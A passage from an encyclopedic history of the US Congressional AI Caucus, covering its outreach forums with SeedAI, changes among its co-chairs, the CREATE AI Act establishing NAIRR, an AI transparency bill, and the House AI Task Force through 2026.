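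SeedAI had close connections to the caucus and the industry. Carson had been McCaul's legislative director, according to Wilson Center's *Austin Carson*, and then set up the Washington office of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. These connections probably made the partnership easier to arrange, and they gave a recent industry lobbyist's new organization a prominent place in the caucus's work. The caucus called the project its own "core initiative", while Carson later described it as a SeedAI program with the caucus as a partner. Carson's description fits the House's limits on caucus resources better.

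SeedAI and the caucus held the first event with Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Eshoo was the one member of Congress on the invitation in TheBridge's *Community connecting tech, policy and politics*. Participants could join private discussions on five subjects:

- fairness in AI;
- how communities and AI startups could help each other;
- what communities needed in order to build AI;
- the people and tools needed to test it;
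- its use in the public sector.

Fourteen of the 16 organizations on the invitation were companies, including Google, Meta, Palantir and Nvidia. The other two were Black in AI, a group for Black researchers, and the California College of the Arts. That was a narrow group for a conversation about communities that lacked access to AI. The caucus had faced a similar concern over its first briefing in 2017.

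The next forum was better suited to the project's purpose. According to the invitation from TheBridge, it took place on the South Side of Chicago on 4 August 2022, with Representative Robin Kelly, an official from the National Science Foundation and the founder of Black Tech Street, a group that promotes Black participation in technology. In the October 2022 talk, Carson said that participants at Stanford could discuss what the technology industry had done about its known problems, while those in Chicago could hear what local people had experienced and which outside assumptions about them were wrong.

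The evidence of results comes mainly from SeedAI. In *Written Comments* to a Senate forum on AI, Carson reported that the first year included events in Palo Alto, Chicago, Houston and Washington. SeedAI then expanded the work into a program called Hack the Future. According to testimony from SeedAI, it also worked with the caucus and others in early 2023 to plan a large public event to test AI models for flaws, and held a pilot with Houston Community College students that March. These activities suggest that some of the contacts lasted. But in the comments, Carson does not credit the forums with a bill, a federal program or new funding for the communities they visited.

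### The departures of McNerney and Gonzalez

Both co-chairs had announced their retirement from the House before the first forum. Gonzalez announced his on 16 September 2021. The Ohio Republican Party had censured him for voting to impeach Trump after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Trump had endorsed a challenger, Max Miller, in the primary. Gonzalez said that he was leaving mainly for his family life, but that "toxic dynamics" in his party were also a significant factor, according to Roll Call's *Ohio Republican who voted to impeach Trump decides not to seek reelection* (2021). He was likely to lose the primary, but this was not certain because he had raised more money than Miller.

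McNerney, who was 70 and in his eighth term, announced his retirement on 18 January 2022 and gave no reason. California had just redrawn his district, and Republicans said he was leaving to avoid defeat. Payton reported in the Contra Costa Herald that observers considered the new district more favorable to Republicans than the old one. But voters within its boundaries had chosen Joe Biden over Donald Trump in 2020 by 55 percent to 43, and analysts at Inside Elections rated the seat solidly Democratic.

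By October 2022, three months before both co-chairs, McNerney and Gonzalez, left the House, Carson was calling McCaul the caucus's "soon-to-be chair". This time, the successors were in place before the co-chairs left.

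## Anna Eshoo and Michael McCaul, 2023 to 2024

### From vice chairs to co-chairs

Eshoo and McCaul rose from vice chair to co-chair after McNerney and Gonzalez left the House in January 2023, and the House register listed them by 2 March. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, took over the vice-chair posts, probably in the first seven months of 2023. They held the posts when all four officers introduced a bill on 28 July, according to Barnabi's *AI Caucus introduces legislation to ‘spur groundbreaking scientific research’*.

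Obernolte had the most technical training of the four. He earned a master's degree in AI in 1997 and had started a video game company at age 20, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). Beyer was studying part-time for a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University, partly to inform his work in Congress, the Falls Church News-Press (2023) reported.

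| Officer | Committees, 2023–2024 | Relevant experience | Main concerns about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Eshoo | Energy and Commerce | Led the 2020 bill for a NAIRR task force | Researchers' access to computing power; transparency |
| Michael McCaul | Foreign Affairs (chair) | Co-chaired the Cybersecurity Caucus | National security; competition with US adversaries |
| Don Beyer | Ways and Means; previously eight years on Science | Studying machine learning | Transparency, bias, jobs, elections, suicide prevention |
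| Jay Obernolte | Energy and Commerce; Science | Master's degree in AI; founder of a software company | Access for academics and small companies; explicit deepfakes |

Of the four caucus officers, only Obernolte sat on the Science Committee, which would decide whether their joint bill advanced. McCaul chaired a full committee, but it had no jurisdiction over the bill.

Beyer was more open to regulation than the earlier co-chairs had been. In August 2023 he favored a new agency to regulate AI but doubted that the tools to control the technology existed yet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Leading House Democrat advocates new agency to regulate AI* (2023).

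### From the NAIRR task force to the CREATE AI Act

Eshoo's main AI project began before she was a caucus officer. On 4 June 2020 she introduced H.R. 7096, a bill to set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). LegiScan's *US HB7096* lists Eshoo, seven other Democrats and one Republican, Gonzalez, as sponsors. The Democrats included McNerney, who was caucus co-chair at the time.

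The bill died in the House Science Committee, but Congress put the proposal into the same defense policy law as the National AI Initiative Act. The resulting task force of experts from universities, government and industry published a plan in January 2023 for building and running the NAIRR.

Six months later, the four officers introduced the Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI) Act, H.R. 5077, to carry out many of the task force's recommendations. Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young, Cory Booker and Mike Rounds introduced a companion bill. Young had sponsored the Senate version of Delaney's FUTURE of AI Act in 2017.

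The bill addressed a gap between companies and everyone else. Advanced AI research requires a great deal of computing power, and Eshoo said only a few large technology companies had access to it. The NAIRR would give researchers, educators and students outside those companies:

- computing resources, including open-source software and a controlled way to work with AI models;
- data, including selected datasets and a shared collection for AI research;
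- training, teaching materials and technical support;
- testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out AI systems, including a joint project with NIST.

The testbeds would have helped researchers develop their own systems and evaluate those built by others. The bill could therefore have supported independent checks on commercial AI, although it did not require companies to submit their models for testing.

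The officers gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Eshoo wanted universities, nonprofits and government to be able to develop safe and ethical AI. McCaul wanted the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries. Obernolte spoke of students, entrepreneurs and small technology companies, while Beyer said the resource would help "even students like me". The reasons were compatible because the bill would expand access to AI without settling how the government should regulate it.

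Its supporters included Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic, so at least some companies with large computing resources did not see it as a threat. SeedAI and the trade association ITI, which had both worked with the caucus before, also supported it.

It was less clear who would pay for the NAIRR. MeriTalk reported that in October 2023 Beyer described it as a large collection of reliable data that the government would drive but not fund. His description left out the computing power, training and testbeds in the bill, all of which cost money. Even if Congress authorized the resource, it would have to appropriate any federal money separately.

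### The pilot and the committee votes

The NSF began a pilot of the NAIRR in January 2024, before the House Science Committee had voted on the CREATE AI Act. The pilot aimed to connect researchers with the data and other resources they needed for advanced AI work. It made the act less urgent in one respect, because the project could start without a new law. But the pilot had no legislation of its own to protect it if a later administration or Congress lost interest.

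Frank Lucas, who by then chaired the House Science Committee, made this argument when the committee considered the bill on 11 September 2024. In his opening statement, he said that authorizing the NAIRR would ensure that its research could continue. The bill was one of nine on AI before the committee that day, and Lucas stressed that none of them imposed regulations or burdensome requirements.

The committee probably approved the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077). Lucas supported all nine bills, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024), a science policy group, reported that three others had advanced with bipartisan support, but neither source gives the result for this one. The bill expired without becoming law when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

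Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the CREATE AI Act as H.R. 2385 on 26 March 2025. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned of new political challenges, particularly from the Trump administration. The bill still drew 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*.

On 25 June 2026 the Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. According to the House Science Committee, Obernolte offered a revised text with technical changes, and the committee also accepted an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make the NAIRR's resources work together. Obernolte argued that as computing needs grew, advanced research might be done only "behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Eshoo had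 made a similar argument three years earlier.

In September 2026 the committee vote was still the last action on the bill. The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the 119th Congress ends in January 2027. Other bills have also been delayed. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported in September that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

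Obernolte also tried to put the NAIRR into law through a broad AI framework, which he proposed in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The framework would also cover the safety of the most advanced models and monitor AI's effects on workers. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would override many state AI laws for three years. The NAIRR could become law as part of this larger deal, as the task force did through the defense law in 2020, but the deal would tie a proposal with unanimous committee support to the much more contentious question of state regulation.

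### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Beyer and Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act on 22 December 2023. It would have required companies to disclose information about their foundation models, which are trained on broad data and power chatbots and other generative AI.

The bill gave the job of writing the rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. The FTC would consult NIST, the Copyright Office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It would then set standards for what companies had to tell the FTC and what they had to tell the public. The information would cover:

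- the data used to train the model;
- the way the company trained it;
- whether the company collected users' data while they were using the model.

The standards would have applied to "high-impact" models, and the bill was meant to protect small companies and researchers from heavy demands. Its practical effect would have depended largely on which models counted as high-impact and how much detail the FTC required.

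Beyer argued that people needed this information to decide whether to trust a model for a particular purpose. A biased system could contribute to a faulty medical decision or lead to a rejected housing or loan application. Disclosure could help outsiders find such a bias in the training data, but it would not necessarily explain why a model gave one person a particular answer. Beyer raised that harder technical problem when he called these models a "black box".

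The sponsors also hoped to help copyright owners, who could better judge whether to take legal action if they knew what data a company had used. The bill did not decide whether such use was lawful.

Beyer and Eshoo, the two Democratic officers, used their caucus titles when they announced the transparency bill, which proposed duties for companies. The bill appears to have been their own project rather than a caucus position, because McCaul and Obernolte did not introduce it with them, whereas all four officers had introduced the CREATE AI Act five months earlier. This does not prove that McCaul and Obernolte opposed the transparency bill.

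The bill did not become law, but the Science Committee took up a related idea in September 2024. H.R. 9466, from Republican Jim Baird of Indiana and Democrat Ted Lieu of California, was meant to create a standard way to describe an AI system's training data, performance and risks. Lucas compared it to a nutrition label. In June 2026, Roll Call reported, the committee approved a bill for a NIST pilot program on voluntary resources for documenting AI models. These proposals show some agreement that better documentation would be useful, but they left out the legal duty central to Beyer and Eshoo's bill.

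### The contest over the speakership

The officers were also trying to pass their bills during a leadership crisis in the House. On 3 October 2023 the House removed Kevin McCarthy as Speaker, and Republicans struggled for about three weeks to agree on a successor. On 16 October, Beyer said at a Washington Post event that work on AI and government spending had stopped.

Beyer had hoped that Congress would pass two or three AI bills before the end of the year. He thought the CREATE AI Act was a good candidate because it had bipartisan support and was "not so much regulation". He also wanted federal contractors to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which he called the best available standard for ethical and responsible AI. Gonzalez had asked NIST for such a framework in 2019. The House had no Speaker, but Beyer expected President Biden to require contractors to use the framework through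 an executive order later that month.

The contest for Speaker explains only part of the delay to the CREATE AI Act. The House elected Mike Johnson on 25 October 2023, but the Science Committee did not consider the bill until more than ten months later. Congress also had urgent spending decisions to make in autumn 2023, with government funding due to expire on 17 November.

McCarthy's removal also affected a bipartisan AI working group. He had organized the group, and Beyer was a member, according to Barnabi in *Rep. Don Beyer to serve on bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*. Any future group with the Speaker's backing would depend on Johnson.

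### The House AI Task Force

Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced the House AI Task Force on 20 February 2024. They asked it for a report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, according to Johnson's office (2024). Obernolte became chair and Lieu became co-chair. Eshoo and Beyer were members, which left McCaul as the only one of the four caucus officers without a seat.

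The Task Force was the latest of several AI groups in the House. The New Democrat Coalition, an organization of House Democrats, had formed its own AI working group in August 2023. The coalition's *New Dems Announce First Ever Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2023) names Derek Kilmer, an early member of the AI Caucus, as chair and Beyer as one of five vice chairs. These groups shared some members, but the Task Force had the backing of both party leaders.

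That backing gave the Task Force advantages over the caucus. Johnson and Jeffries chose members from the main committees with authority over AI, and the Task Force consulted those committees on its recommendations. This partly addressed Bill Foster's 2019 complaint that no House committee was in charge of AI. Foster was now a member of the Task Force, as was Michael Cloud, who had spoken in favor of McNerney's AI in Government Act.

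The Task Force held 25 hearings and roundtables over ten months and heard from industry, government and civil society. Bloomberg Government reported that Obernolte departed from the usual practice of organizing meetings around seniority and party. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat from New York, praised the result as collaborative. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said Obernolte encouraged colleagues to learn for themselves and did not push his own conclusions. This approach resembled the caucus's earlier aim of educating members before they legislated, but the Task Force also had to produce a report.

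The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence delivered its report on 17 December 2024, about two weeks before the end of the 118th Congress. The report made dozens of recommendations on education, the workforce, national security and other subjects, which Obernolte described as "a giant to-do list for future Congresses". According to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from Hakeem Jeffries's office, Lieu called the report only a first step and acknowledged that much remained uncertain.

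The Task Force included leaders of the caucus, but it is harder to show that it used the caucus's work. Johnson said the members had expertise in AI and represented the relevant committees. Obernolte met both conditions through his degree, career and committee seats, none of which depended on his caucus post. The post may have made him better known as an AI specialist, but it was probably not the main reason for his appointment.

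There is stronger evidence that the Task Force displaced the caucus as the place where the House worked out its AI agenda. When Lucas opened the Science Committee's meeting in September 2024, he introduced the nine bills by quoting Johnson on the launch of the Task Force. He did not mention the caucus, even though its officers had introduced one of the bills. Obernolte and Lieu had introduced another, to create a center for research on AI safety and reliability, and Lucas identified them as the Task Force's leaders.

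The caucus was still in the House register in September 2024, and Beyer was still using his caucus title alongside his Task Force membership that October, in ARLnow's *Beyer Statement on President Biden’s National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Task Force took over the work that most needed support from party leaders and committees, but the caucus could continue its educational work.

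### The four co-chairs from 2025

Eshoo did not run for re-election in 2024 and left the House in January 2025. The Committee on House Administration's *119th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2025), a register dated 15 April 2025, lists four co-chairs: Beyer, Obernolte, McCaul and Doris Matsui, a Democrat who has represented Sacramento since 2005. Both vice chairs had become co-chairs for the second time in a row.

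The larger team made the caucus less vulnerable to a single departure. The register names an aide in each co-chair's office, so the caucus had four staff contacts, up from two in 2023. These aides still had other duties. Obernolte's aide, for example, was also the contact for the Advanced Air Mobility Caucus.

In July 2026, the Congressional AI Caucus website still listed the same four co-chairs. By then Obernolte was sponsoring a bill to give a permanent legal basis to the federal AI standards center at NIST, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center, which Obernolte considered too little. He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because the right amount was still uncertain.

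Three of the four co-chairs are set to stay in the House after the November 2026 elections. Obernolte won another term (Associated Press, *Republican Jay Obernolte wins reelection to U.S. House*), and Beyer declared victory on election night (Leayman, 2026, *Warner, Beyer claim reelection wins at Alexandria election night rally*). Matsui, who is 82, defeated Mai Vang, a fellow Democrat who had called for generational change (Associated Press, 2026, *Democrat Doris Matsui wins reelection to U.S. House*). McCaul did not seek re-election, so the caucus will need another Republican to keep two co-chairs from each party.
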